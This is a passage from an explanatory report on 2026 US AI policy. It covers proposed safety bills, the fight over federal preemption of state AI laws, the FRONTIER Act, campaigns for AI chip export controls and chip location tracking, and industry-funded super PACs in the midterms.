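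Gottheimer compared this to giving every agent a driver's license. The comparison is too strong, since drivers must have a license and the institute's standards are usually voluntary. The standards might have helped Hugging Face spot the intruders, but they wouldn't have required OpenAI to run a safer test. Lawler presented the bill as an alternative to slowing down, saying "A pause is not a safeguard," according to IANS's *US lawmakers seek controls on rogue AI*.

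Their American AI Security Act, introduced on 10 November, goes much further. Developers would have to give the National Security Agency access to their most powerful models before releasing them. The agency would have 30 days, extendable by another 30, to look for capabilities that could help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. A developer would generally have to follow the agency's recommendations before release. If the agency missed its deadline, the developer could release the model.

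MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports Gottheimer's view that private testers lack the security clearances and the capacity to replace the government. Of the recent House bills, his comes closest to what CAIP wanted, but if the NSA had too few people to meet the bill's deadline, models would go through by default.

### From an advocate's draft to a member's bill

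An outside group's draft has no standing in Congress until a member introduces it. Groups usually approach an aide first, who decides whether the idea is worth the member's time. The office then keeps the parts it likes, congressional lawyers put the text into legal form, and the member looks for a cosponsor, preferably from the other party. Endorsements matter at this stage because offices prefer bills that might pass. Green-Lowe wrote that one of the questions aides asked him most often was what some other group thought of his policy.

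Companies also draft bills and pitch them to Congress. In October 2026 Politico reported that Anthropic was showing lawmakers its own draft, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. The draft would require testing, independent evaluation and incident reports, but only a federal judge could halt a model, at the Commerce Department's request. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called it "pretty reasonable", though weaker than the FRONTIER Act, the House bill on audits and safety plans. Anthropic's bill was still a private draft in early November, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). Anthropic has far more money than CAIP had, but it still needs a member of Congress to introduce the bill.

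The proposals differ most in who could stop a dangerous model, and when:

| Proposal | Who could stop a model | When |
|---|---|---|
| CAIP's model law (2025 edition) | A new federal office | Before deployment, if an audit didn't satisfy it |
| AI Kill Switch Act | The secretary of homeland security | After a serious incident |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | A new federal department | At any time for superintelligence; before deployment for other advanced systems |
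| American AI Security Act | The federal government, after an NSA review | Before release, for up to 60 days or until the developer follows the NSA's recommendations |
| Anthropic's draft | A federal judge | When a disaster is imminent that could cost over $1 billion or leave more than 50 people dead or badly hurt |
| Stop Rogue AI Act | Nobody, though network owners could cut off agents | – |

### Why the bills stall

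Most bills die in committee. A chair can ignore a bill for the full two years of a Congress, and many do, because committees have time for only a few. This is worse for AI bills, because AI involves so many subjects that several committees can claim it. A bill that gets out of committee still needs time on the House floor, which the majority's leaders control.

One remedy would be a special committee on AI. Hakeem Jeffries, who is set to become speaker in January, had not ruled one out as of October. But according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against it to protect their own committees' jurisdiction. In the Senate, Democrats kept Chuck Schumer as their leader over Chris Van Hollen, who had backed a joint House-Senate committee.

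Every bill described here expires when the current Congress ends in early January, and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it. Lieu wants the Kill Switch Act passed before then, but at the end of November it was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. If it fails there, he will be in a better position to reintroduce it, because House Democrats elected him to their fourth-highest post on 18 November.

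### The caucus and the new majorities

The next day Whitesides, Moran and Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat, launched the House AI Safety and Innovation Caucus. The caucus, a voluntary group with no power to approve bills, plans to write and endorse safety legislation, brief members after AI incidents and put congressional offices in touch with outside experts, according to the Office of Rep. George Whitesides' *Reps. Whitesides, Moran, and Beyer Launch First Congressional Caucus Focused on AI* (2026). CAIP tried to do much of this with a staff of ten, but the caucus would be harder for members to ignore because it is made up of their colleagues rather than lobbyists.

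Besides the three co-chairs, the caucus has 26 founding members. Seven are Republicans, which Smalley (2026), in *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns*, considers notable given the White House's opposition to AI regulation. Four of the seven represent Utah or Nebraska, where Encode and the Secure AI Project had campaigned for state bills. This may be a coincidence, but it is what one would expect if those campaigns had any effect in Washington. The founding members also include both Casar and Obernolte, who want very different laws, so the members' agreement that AI safety matters won't resolve much of their disagreement over legislation.

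In November, two of the founding members, Sara Jacobs (a California Democrat) and Celeste Maloy (a Utah Republican), joined Beyer in releasing the outline of another AI bill. Members of Congress often circulate an outline before introducing a bill, to collect objections and supporters while the text is still easy to change.

Democrats will hold at least 259 House seats in January, against 173 for the Republicans, and 56 of the 100 Senate seats. They can then choose which AI bills get hearings and pass them in the House without Republican votes. In the Senate, they will need at least four Republicans to reach the 60 votes that end debate. That seems possible, since Hawley and other Republican senators have shown an interest in AI laws.

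President Trump is a much bigger obstacle. In September he called the claim that AI will take over and destroy the world a "hoax". If he vetoed a bill, Democrats would need 11 Republican senators and about 31 Republican representatives to override him. The caucus's seven Republican founders and Moran add up to eight. Unless Trump changes his mind, a safety law will probably have to be mild enough for him to sign, or part of a bill he can't risk vetoing.

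## The fight over federal preemption of state AI laws

Preemption means a federal law displaces state laws on the same subject. Congress has passed no safety law for frontier AI, but since 2025 President Trump and some members of Congress have tried several times to stop the states from having their own. By the start of December 2026, Congress had enacted none of these proposals, and the newest one would leave the strictest state laws in force.

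A federal law can set a floor, which lets states require more, or a ceiling, which doesn't. New York's RAISE Act, for example, will give AI developers 72 hours to report a serious safety incident. A federal draft from June 2026 would have given them 15 days, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. If the federal deadline were a floor, developers would still have to report to New York within 72 hours. If it were a ceiling, New York couldn't enforce its deadline, and developers could take the full 15 days. The fight began over a third option, in which Congress bans state laws without replacing them with a federal rule.

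### The ten-year moratorium

In 2025 House Republicans added a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws to the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, a budget bill that needed only a simple majority in the Senate instead of the usual 60 votes. The moratorium would have stopped states from enforcing most laws that restricted AI models, AI systems or automated decisions, but not laws that made AI easier to use. In *Congress Should Do Something* (2026), Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI writes that it would have replaced the states' laws with "essentially nothing".

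Much of the opposition came from state officials. Encode promoted a letter from 260 state lawmakers from every state, led by a South Carolina Republican and a South Dakota Democrat. The lawmakers warned about children's safety online, scams against the elderly and risks to patients. Seventeen Republican governors, dozens of attorneys general and many child-safety groups also objected.

Supporters tried to compromise by shortening the moratorium to five years, but this failed. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, forced a vote on removing it, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove it. Senators who had supported the moratorium probably voted for removal once its defeat was clear, so the margin is poor evidence of how many opposed the idea.

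Encode and its allies could publicize objections, but only a senator could force that vote. Blackburn may also have wanted to preserve a law in her own state, Tennessee's ELVIS Act, which protects people from unauthorized AI replicas and which the moratorium might have blocked. She was open to national rules and later proposed a federal AI framework herself.

### The defense bill and the executive order

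Supporters tried again that autumn to pass preemption, this time through the annual defense bill. In November Trump declared that the country "MUST have one Federal Standard" (Jung 2026, *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*). ARI publicized another letter opposing preemption, signed by 280 state lawmakers from 43 states, including 176 Democrats and 103 Republicans (Americans for Responsible Innovation, *280 State Lawmakers Urge Opposition to AI Law Preemption in the NDAA*). The defense bill text that Congress released on 7 December did not include preemption.

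Four days later Trump signed an executive order against "onerous" state AI laws. A president can't repeal a state law, so the order told the Justice Department to challenge these laws in court and the Commerce Department to withhold some broadband funding from states that kept them. It also told other agencies to review their own grants for the same purpose. The broadband program is worth $42.5 billion, but the order threatened only the remaining money that wasn't for building networks, according to eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance*. David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, said the administration would leave child-safety laws alone.

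The order's legal theory was weak. An expert quoted in IAPP's *Renewed push to preempt US state AI laws gains steam* said of a draft that the Justice Department normally argues that federal law displaces state law when Congress has set a federal standard, and here Congress had set none. Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, said that "an executive order can't block states". *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, 2026) quotes criticism from DeSantis, other politicians, and civil-rights, consumer and digital-rights groups. None of these groups specializes in AI catastrophes.

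Colorado's attorney general threatened to sue. Attorneys general from 22 states and the District of Columbia, including two Republicans, objected to a related effort at the Federal Communications Commission. Broadband Breakfast concluded that the administration's campaign had "stalled in the courts", but its article describes threats of lawsuits and no rulings. The order didn't stop New York or Illinois from enacting their safety laws.

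In March 2026 the White House asked Congress to preempt state AI laws, which the executive order couldn't do. Its framework would have overridden state laws on developers' liability and created no new federal regulator, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump AI Framework Would Preempt State Laws* (2026). Technology companies praised it. State lawmakers objected that they would lose their laws on safety and discrimination, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump AI Framework Irks State Lawmakers Fearing Weaker Rules* (2026).

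### The Great American AI Act

Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who had supported the moratorium, spent months looking for a Democrat to join him on a preemption bill and found Lori Trahan of Massachusetts. She wrote that the hacking abilities of Mythos, an Anthropic model, had persuaded her to act. On 4 June 2026 they released a draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act.

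The draft offered federal safety rules in exchange for a three-year ban on state laws "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model. The draft defined development as everything a company does before releasing a model, including training, testing and deciding whether it is safe to release. States could still have regulated how people use AI and enforced general laws, such as those against fraud. The largest developers would have had to publish safety plans, report incidents and hire licensed auditors every six months.

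Trahan's office said California would lose a law requiring summaries of training data and part of a law on watermarks. It also said the frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized". Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) points out that the draft did not distinguish between federalizing a law and preempting it.

People disagreed about how many other state laws the draft would preempt. Bullock expected courts to consider a state law's practical effect as well as its stated subject. He cited a Supreme Court case in which federal law barred states from regulating slaughterhouses, and the Court struck down California's ban on selling meat from mistreated pigs because the ban regulated slaughterhouses in practice. Similarly, if a state regulated what a released chatbot says to children, and the company could comply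 only by retraining the model, a court could treat the law as a regulation of development. Bullock thought the draft would almost certainly preempt a Texas law against building AI that impersonates a child in sexual conversations, and might preempt Idaho's chatbot law.

More than 130 organizations gathered by Demand Progress made a similar argument in a joint letter, which Check My Ads' *Opposition to the Great American AI Act* reproduces. They added that companies wouldn't need to win in court, because the prospect of years of litigation would discourage state attorneys general with small budgets. The phrase is vague enough to make that a real danger. But the signatories went too far in claiming that the ban was no narrower than earlier ones, since the 2025 moratorium covered the use of AI systems as well as their development and was meant to last ten years.

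Much of this campaign took place outside the AI safety field. The letter's published signatories include the Alliance for Secure AI and Economic Security California Action, but not ARI or Encode. Most of the others are unions, child-safety groups, consumer organizations and artists' associations. The AFL-CIO, the country's largest union federation, issued its own statement against preemption, according to MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws*.

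ARI and Encode concentrated on Trahan. While she was still negotiating with Republicans, they joined Demand Progress, Public Citizen and two other groups in a petition asking her not to cosponsor a preemption bill. Encode reported more than 3,800 signatures from Massachusetts voters, though not necessarily from her district. ARI also ran advertisements in the state. Trahan released the draft despite these efforts.

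Opposition to the draft grew after its release. On 16 June, 203 state legislators (104 Democrats, 98 Republicans and one independent) asked Congress to remove the preemption clause, according to Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026). *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that the leaders of the House Democrats' AI commission said the draft "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue". Two technology trade associations supported the draft, but some industry groups opposed it, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026).

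### The FRONTIER Act

Obernolte and Trahan moved the safety rules into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, and introduced it on 23 July with a much narrower preemption clause. *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) describes the bill's main terms.

| | June draft | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| State rules displaced | Laws "specifically regulating the development" of any AI model | Developers' duties on catastrophic-risk transparency, outside audits and incident reports |
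| Length of the ban | Three years | No expiry date in the official summary |
| Who must publish a safety plan | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | Frontier developers with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI spending over three years |
| Who must hire a licensed verification organization | The same companies | Frontier developers with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI spending over three years |
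| Federal overseer | Center for AI Standards and Innovation | A new under secretary of commerce for AI security |

The new clause exempts laws that protect minors, rules on the use of AI, and states' own purchasing decisions. It appears to cover the existing safety laws in California, New York and Illinois, because the summary names them as targets, even though it also refers to "new" state obligations.

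In return, the bill goes further than the state laws in some ways. Verification organizations would have to judge whether a company had reduced the risks enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh them, which is a harder test than whether the company followed its own plan. If an organization found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the case to the commerce secretary, who could suspend work on the model. A provisional suspension would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, with renewals if the danger continued.

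*The FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) would let state attorneys general help enforce the federal rules, but a state couldn't sue a company over a violation of the verification rules while the Justice Department was suing it over the same violation. If the state had sued first, its case would pause. A Justice Department that opposed strict enforcement could therefore delay state cases by bringing a weak one. The bill would also protect licensed verification organizations from lawsuits over a catastrophe, under both state and federal law, except for willful misconduct. If a verifier carelessly approved a model that then killed people, their families couldn't sue it for negligence.

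In *Reps. Trahan and Obernolte Introduce Revised AI Regulatory Measure*, Americans for Responsible Innovation welcomed some of the changes. But it still objected to the preemption clause and complained that employees would have no channel for reporting violations.

The clause matters more now than it did in July because California may strengthen its law. The FRONTIER Act as introduced would probably block the independent testing and faster incident reports that the state's experts proposed in November, since it reserves those subjects for the federal government. The Act doesn't reserve shutdown orders, so California might still be able to adopt the experts' proposal on those.

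### The case for one national standard

Supporters of preemption worry that state laws will impose conflicting duties. The sponsors of the FRONTIER Act promise a uniform standard in place of a patchwork of state rules (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). Representative Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican and cosponsor, warned that fifty different state laws could make the country fall behind China.

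Only three states so far have frontier safety laws, and a company can satisfy all three by following the strictest rule on each point. The laws would directly conflict only if one state required something that another prohibited, and the sponsors' announcement gives no example of this. Separate forms and legal advice for each state still cost money, and those costs would grow if many more states passed their own versions.

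Another argument for preemption is that small companies can't afford a lawyer for every state. This has some force against state laws that apply to AI developers of any size, but much less against frontier safety laws, which impose most of their duties on large companies. The FRONTIER Act would displace only frontier safety rules, so it would save startups very little.

The argument from interstate commerce is better. A company usually trains a model once and sells it throughout the country, so a California rule on training affects customers in Ohio who had no vote on it. The Constitution gives Congress power over trade between states for reasons like this. Federal agencies also have more staff and legal authority than state agencies. Bullock doubts that New York's financial regulator could supervise California software companies as closely as the Commerce Department could.

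That is a good reason to have federal rules, but a federal floor would provide them too. The case for a ceiling depends on whether uniformity is worth giving up stricter state laws and whether Congress would keep its law up to date. ARI's president, Brad Carson, called preemption a "generational mistake" because states have often acted on technology while Congress stalled. Robert Weissman of Public Citizen feared that modest federal rules would "quickly grow stale" and leave states unable to respond to new harms.

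### Trading state laws for federal rules

Safety groups agreed that the June draft's ban was too broad, but disagreed about whether to accept a narrower one. Bullock, who called the draft the best federal framework anyone had proposed, was willing to. He said it would be reasonable to give up the states' rules on transparency, audits and incident reports in exchange for strong federal rules on the same subjects, a trade he calls one-to-one preemption.

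Bullock's main reason was that the state laws are hard to enforce well. The Illinois law doesn't let regulators write detailed rules for its audits, so he expects auditors to compete by being easy on the companies that pay them. In California, xAI meets the law's requirements with a very general safety plan, and the state has no realistic way to demand more. The June draft would have let the Commerce Department set minimum standards for both audits and plans.

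He also thought Washington needed to build this expertise before an emergency. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreign nationals from Anthropic's Fable 5 model, which in practice forced the company to withdraw it from the public. Whether or not the danger justified this, officials were improvising with powers Congress had designed for other purposes.

Even so, Bullock judged that the June draft would do more harm than good. It would have blocked state laws from 2027 through 2029, when he expected AI to be more dangerous and voters to be more willing to regulate it. Its benefits also depended on Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who had shown little interest in AI safety.

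Bullock predicted that most of the AI safety community would support the draft, or at least stop opposing it, if it clearly limited the ban to the three frontier safety laws. The FRONTIER Act comes close to that limit, but ARI still opposed its preemption clause. In September, ARI and several other safety groups asked the Senate for a federal floor, meaning a law that lets states go further. On that evidence, Bullock underestimated how committed some of the largest groups were to a floor.

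The Alliance for Secure AI took a middle position. Its chief executive, Brendan Steinhauser, praised the June draft's attention to catastrophic risk and said that a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts", which leaves room for accepting preemption in exchange for federal protections. The group still signed the joint letter urging Congress to reject the draft. In August, one of its staff called for a federal framework in *Congress needs an AI framework now* (Fortune, 2026).

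These groups want similar rules and disagree mostly about where the next good law will come from. A group that expects California to adopt strong rules in 2027 has a lot to lose from a federal law that bars stricter state rules, while a group that doubts any state can supervise the companies has less to lose. The July attack on Hugging Face gives some support to both views, because it made a federal emergency power look more useful, but California's governor was quicker than Congress to respond with new rules.

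### Trahan's rewrite and where the bill stands

In November Trahan began rewriting the FRONTIER Act so that it would override only state laws less strict than the federal one. The new version would also widen incident reporting and require disclosures and audits when AI systems help build their successors, according to a Politico report that Lau and colleagues summarize. ARI and Encode had wanted federal law to be a floor like this, and New York could keep its 72-hour deadline under it.

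It may not always be obvious which law is stricter. A state could set a shorter deadline than Congress but count fewer events as incidents, and a company might argue that the state law is weaker overall. The rewrite would cause fewer lawsuits if it compared laws one duty at a time.

Obernolte had not agreed to the changes by 1 December. If federal law set only minimum standards, companies would still face different rules in different states, which he set out to prevent. Saxena reported that Obernolte had hoped in September for a hearing in November and a floor vote in December. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) shows that the House referred the bill to two committees on the day he introduced it.

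Trahan could reintroduce the bill without him in the new Congress. But Axios predicted in June that a Democratic House would probably work from the party's own AI framework instead of her bipartisan deal. Switching to a federal floor, which states could exceed, may help her with the Democrats who rejected the June draft. It will be harder to sell to Trump, who wants a single national standard.

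## The campaign for tighter export controls on AI chips

In 2026 Congress came closer to limiting exports of AI chips than to passing any of the safety bills. Training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of these chips, and only a few companies can make them. The American company Nvidia designs most of them, TSMC manufactures them in Taiwan, and ASML in the Netherlands builds the machines that print the finest circuits. Governments can count chips and require licenses to export them, which is easier than stopping people from copying software or ideas. Matsakis reported in 2023 that some of the new AI groups in Washington wanted tighter limits on chip sales to China.

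### What safety groups hope to gain

Chip controls could slow Chinese developers and protect an American lead, which might give American companies time to test their models without fearing that a Chinese rival would overtake them. Some advocates care more about a future treaty. If countries agreed to limit AI training, inspectors could check compliance by counting chips, which are much easier to find than code.

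A group that wants a worldwide pause could reasonably oppose a chip ban that a group focused on the American lead would support. A lead helps safety only if the leader spends the extra time on safety. ARI has supported chip limits partly because they would leave more chips for American labs, which could then build powerful models sooner. Controls might also make a treaty harder to verify. If China responds by making its own chips, outsiders will have more trouble counting them than counting imported Nvidia chips with trackers attached.

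### American buyers first

The Biden administration restricted sales of advanced chips to China in October 2022, and Nvidia later designed a weaker chip, the H20, to comply with the limits. MacKenzie's *ARI Urges Commerce to Restrict H20 Chip Exports* reports that Chinese companies ordered $16 billion worth of H20s and that ARI asked the Commerce Department to restrict that chip too. The Trump administration restricted the H20 in April 2025. In July it said it would lift the restriction as part of an agreement with Beijing in trade talks, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Lawmakers Former Officials Call on Trump to Reverse Decision* (2025).

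ARI then campaigned for the GAIN AI Act, a bill by Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican. The bill would have required companies that wanted to sell advanced chips to China, or to another country under a US arms embargo, to certify that American buyers had priority and wouldn't face a backlog because of the sale. It wouldn't have changed the rules for sales to allies.

In a letter to senators that September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2025) and the conservative think tank American Compass argued that chips were scarce. Nvidia denied this, but its chief executive, Jensen Huang, had just told investors, "Everything's sold out." They added that if Nvidia did have chips to spare, it could serve American customers first and still sell to China. This is a good reply to Nvidia, but it doesn't show that American AI developers lacked chips. Brookings' *Why the GAIN AI Act would undermine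 US AI preeminence* quotes Microsoft's finance chief as saying that the company had been short of space and power, not processors. Priority access to chips would do little to help a customer in that position.

Several advocates of a tougher policy toward Beijing also supported the bill. ARI's Brad Carson signed a joint letter with Matt Pottinger, a former deputy national security adviser, and three other former security officials (MacKenzie, *National Security Leaders Urge Congress to Pass GAIN AI Act*). Free-market groups opposed the bill. Americans for Prosperity called it "protectionism dressed up as national security" in *GAIN or Lose act*.

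The Senate included the bill in its version of the annual defense act, which it passed in October 2025. But Nvidia, with White House support, lobbied to have the bill removed, and congressional negotiators left it out of the final text, as they did with preemption. In *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, Eastland quotes Banks's complaint that Nvidia spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists to fight his bill. The dollar figure is probably an exaggeration, because it is slightly more than Nvidia reported spending on all its federal lobbying in 2025.

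On 8 December, the day after Congress released the text of the defense bill, Trump announced that he would let Nvidia sell the H200 to China in exchange for 25% of the revenue. The H200 is much more capable than the H20. In a letter published by the Office of Rep. Amo, a group of lawmakers argued that the payment was probably illegal under the export control law.

### Congressional review of chip sales

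Later that month Representative Brian Mast, the Florida Republican who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, introduced the AI OVERWATCH Act. The bill would require the administration to tell Congress before licensing exports of chips at least as capable as the H20 to China or a few other countries. Congress would then have 30 days to block the sale. According to FDD Action (2026), a hawkish foreign-policy group, Congress has reviewed arms sales in this way since 1976.

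However, Congress could block a license only by passing a joint resolution, which a president who wanted the sale could veto. The review would still have forced the administration, which didn't publish its H200 approvals, to disclose sales in advance.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast Introduces AI OVERWATCH Act to Secure America's Technological Dominance* lists three outside supporters of the bill, FDD Action, American Compass and ARI. The committee approved the bill on 21 January 2026, and senators from both parties supported a Senate version in April.

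### How a chip could prove where it is

Senator Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to catch smuggling after a chip has left the country. It would require exported AI chips to have a way of verifying their location. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank, mentions periodic check-ins with a server as one option. A check-in could work like this:

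1. A server at a known place, such as Singapore, sends the chip a random number.
2. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored in its hardware and sends it back, which shows which chip answered.
3. The server times the reply. No signal can travel faster than light, which covers about 300 km per millisecond. If the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,500 km away, so it can't be in mainland China.
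4. If the reply is too slow, or never comes, the exporter investigates and reports any credible evidence of diversion to the Commerce Department.

Delaying a chip's reply only makes the chip look farther away, so to cheat, a smuggler would have to extract its key and use it on another machine near the server. A more ordinary problem is that a slow internet connection could make an honest customer look suspicious. The method also doesn't stop smuggling by itself, because a chip may already be in a Chinese data center by the time it misses a check-in.

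An industry group that includes Nvidia said that tracking chips was untested and might not be feasible. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require some foreign cloud companies to install Nvidia software that can report where its processors are. The announcement seriously weakens the claim that tracking might not be feasible, although it doesn't show that the software can withstand a determined smuggler.

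### Rented chips and chipmaking tools

Tracking also can't help if a Chinese company rents chips abroad. A developer in Beijing can train a model in a Malaysian data center while every chip stays where its owner said it would be. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) called such remote access "a path of least resistance" around the controls. In November 2026 the Commerce Department issued an interim rule to restrict it, and the revised AI OVERWATCH Act would do so by law.

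The MATCH Act would restrict the machines that China needs to make its own chips. Many of these machines come from foreign companies such as ASML and Tokyo Electron, so the United States would first try to persuade its allies to adopt similar controls and then apply its own rules abroad. ARI endorsed this bill along with the Chip Security Act and the AI OVERWATCH Act.

ARI also worked on enforcement, supporting rewards for people who report chip smuggling and a $215 million budget increase for the Commerce Department bureau that polices exports. Rocco claims in *ARI Applauds Committee Passage of Key Bills Targeting AI Chip Exports* that this approach has strong public support, but the poll results he cites are about autonomous weapons and government surveillance.

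### The Nvidia scandal and the defense bill

Rocco's *Senate NDAA Takes Major Step to Strengthen AI Chip Export Controls* reports that by mid-July 2026, Senate negotiators were planning to put all three bills into the defense act for fiscal 2027. The Senate then failed to start debate on the act because Democrats objected to its cost and to Trump's military actions involving Iran. The House passed its own version on 22 July.

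In late October, The New York Times reported that US intelligence officials considered Alice Huang, a former executive at the Singapore data center company Megaspeed, to be a Chinese intelligence asset. Megaspeed was a major Nvidia customer that already faced allegations of helping restricted chips reach China. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged an affair with her, resigned on 12 November and returned 11 days later, after Trump lobbied the company's board. Jensen Huang has said he doesn't believe she was a spy.

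Citing licensing records that Mast released on 19 November, Lau and colleagues report that the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers by May. Tencent was due to get 150,000 of them and Alibaba 75,000. The Pentagon now lists both as Chinese military companies. None of the approved chips had shipped by May, and Nvidia says it has since stopped its H200 shipments.

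Huang told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). A year earlier, he had told Bloomberg that Nvidia had found "no diversion". Engadget's *6 key takeaways from Jensen Huang's Senate Banking Committee testimony* notes that Nvidia's general counsel had put Megaspeed on a no-sale list months before that interview. Huang said he learned of the ban only later, and that Nvidia had found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips. The Justice Department is still investigating.

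Shortly before the hearing, the committee's chairman, Tim Scott, became the last leader to agree to attach the three bills to the defense act. Negotiators had not published the final text by 4 December. Eastland's account, which relies on people familiar with the talks, gives the main terms.

| Bill | Earlier version | Version cleared in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI OVERWATCH Act | Congress could review and block licenses for chips as capable as the H20 or better | No sales of Blackwell-level chips to China for at least 18 months, plus limits on remote access |
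| Chip Security Act | Location verification | Location tracking or inventory monitoring |
| MATCH Act | No servicing of restricted machines already in China | Servicing allowed with US permission, and a period for talks with allies |

The AI OVERWATCH ban covers Blackwell chips, which are one generation ahead of the H200 and which Trump has repeatedly said China shouldn't have. It would turn his current policy into law, but wouldn't by itself stop him from approving more H200 exports to China. Lau and colleagues described the November draft as a permanent ban. Either negotiators weakened it within a few days or the two accounts describe the same clause differently.

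Both chambers still have to pass the act. In Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026), Darrell West of the Brookings Institution predicted that Trump would have to sign it, because he wants the military spending.

### Objections to the controls

Opponents say controls cost American companies money they would otherwise spend on research. Nvidia's immediate loss looks small. It made $2.4 billion from weaker chips in the region in the three months to October 2026, but it had told investors to expect no revenue from China, and the new ban covers chips it already can't sell there. ASML expects to get about 20% of its revenue from China this year, so it has more to lose from the MATCH Act. Much of the cost would therefore fall on a Dutch company, which may make the Netherlands less willing to cooperate.

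A more serious objection is that controls help China become self-sufficient. *Nvidia's scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls*, an opinion column in The Business Times, calls this the strongest argument against the hawks, because without Nvidia in China, Huawei would have a protected home market in which to improve its chips. In 2025 John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, suggested a compromise that would let Nvidia sell chips slightly better than the best Chinese ones, so that Chinese companies would keep buying American chips without getting the most advanced. The hawks reply that controls have slowed Chinese chipmaking, and the MATCH Act is meant to slow it further.

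The public evidence doesn't settle this dispute. Brookings predicts that China will have enormous computing power within a decade, with or without American chips. That would be a failure for someone who wants a permanent American lead, but an advocate who expects dangerous AI within five years might accept it, because export controls could still delay China during the years that matter most.

Some chips are smuggled into China despite export controls, but that is a stronger reason to improve enforcement than to abandon the controls. ARI's letter cites investigations that found at least $1 billion of advanced Nvidia chips smuggled into China in three months of 2025. That is much less than the $16 billion of H20s that Chinese companies had ordered legally a few months earlier. The true amount of smuggling could be higher, and the two figures cover different chips and periods, but they suggest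 that legal sales can supply China on a scale that smugglers would struggle to match.

It is harder to judge whether the controls make cooperation with China less likely. When ARI asked for limits on the H20, it said they would give Trump leverage in trade talks. But a restriction only gives the president leverage if he can offer to lift it, and a ban in law would take that option away. This gives groups that want a treaty with China a reason to worry. However, when Trump traded away the H20 restriction in July 2025, he did so as part of a trade agreement, not to get China to accept limits on AI.

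### What moved Congress

The timing suggests that the scandal mattered most at the end. Senate negotiators had chosen all three bills for the defense act more than three months before the Times published its story. But the scandal probably explains why the bills survived the final negotiations, where the GAIN AI Act had failed. Nvidia could not repeat its 2025 lobbying campaign, and Republican leaders who had stayed quiet about the H200 now supported restrictions. The midterms also gave them a reason to hurry, since Democrats would control both chambers in January.

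Safety groups seem to have played a supporting role. Mast, Banks and Cotton wanted to restrict China's access to chips for security reasons, and would very likely have objected to the H200 sales without ARI's help. ARI gave them letters, endorsements and a lobbying team, and kept working on the issue after losing in 2025. That may have helped keep the bills ready for a moment like November, though nothing public shows that it changed a vote. ARI's September 2025 letter didn't mention catastrophic risk, so any senators it persuaded weren't necessarily convinced of that danger.

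Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI told Marketplace that at least a couple of the chip measures had as much as a 65% chance of passing. He expected a political bargain in which Trump got Huang back at Nvidia and lawmakers got more control over chip exports.

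## Super PACs in the 2026 midterm elections

Two networks of political committees, both funded largely by people in the AI industry, tried to influence elections to the Congress that will decide on AI safety rules and whether to preempt state AI laws. Leading the Future wants one national framework that overrides stricter state laws. Public First wants stronger safeguards and has fought preemption. Each network has one super PAC supporting Democrats and another supporting Republicans.

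The stated positions of Leading the Future and Public First are closer than their advertising suggests. CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they’re spending on elections* (2026) reports that Josh Vlasto, who co-leads Leading the Future, said the group supported the final, weaker version of New York's RAISE Act. Brad Carson, who runs Americans for Responsible Innovation and co-founded Public First, told CNBC that if Washington produced a comprehensive federal approach, preemption would be "a natural part of our constitutional order".

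### Leading the Future's money

Leading the Future, a super PAC network, started in August 2025. It was modeled on Fairshake, a cryptocurrency super PAC that had spent heavily in 2024 to help friendly candidates and punish others. The main committee passes its money to Think Big, which supports Democrats, and American Mission, which supports Republicans. In October 2026 another committee, Building the Future, began running ads for candidates who favor data centers. The network also has a 501(c)(4) nonprofit, Build American AI, which runs issue ads.

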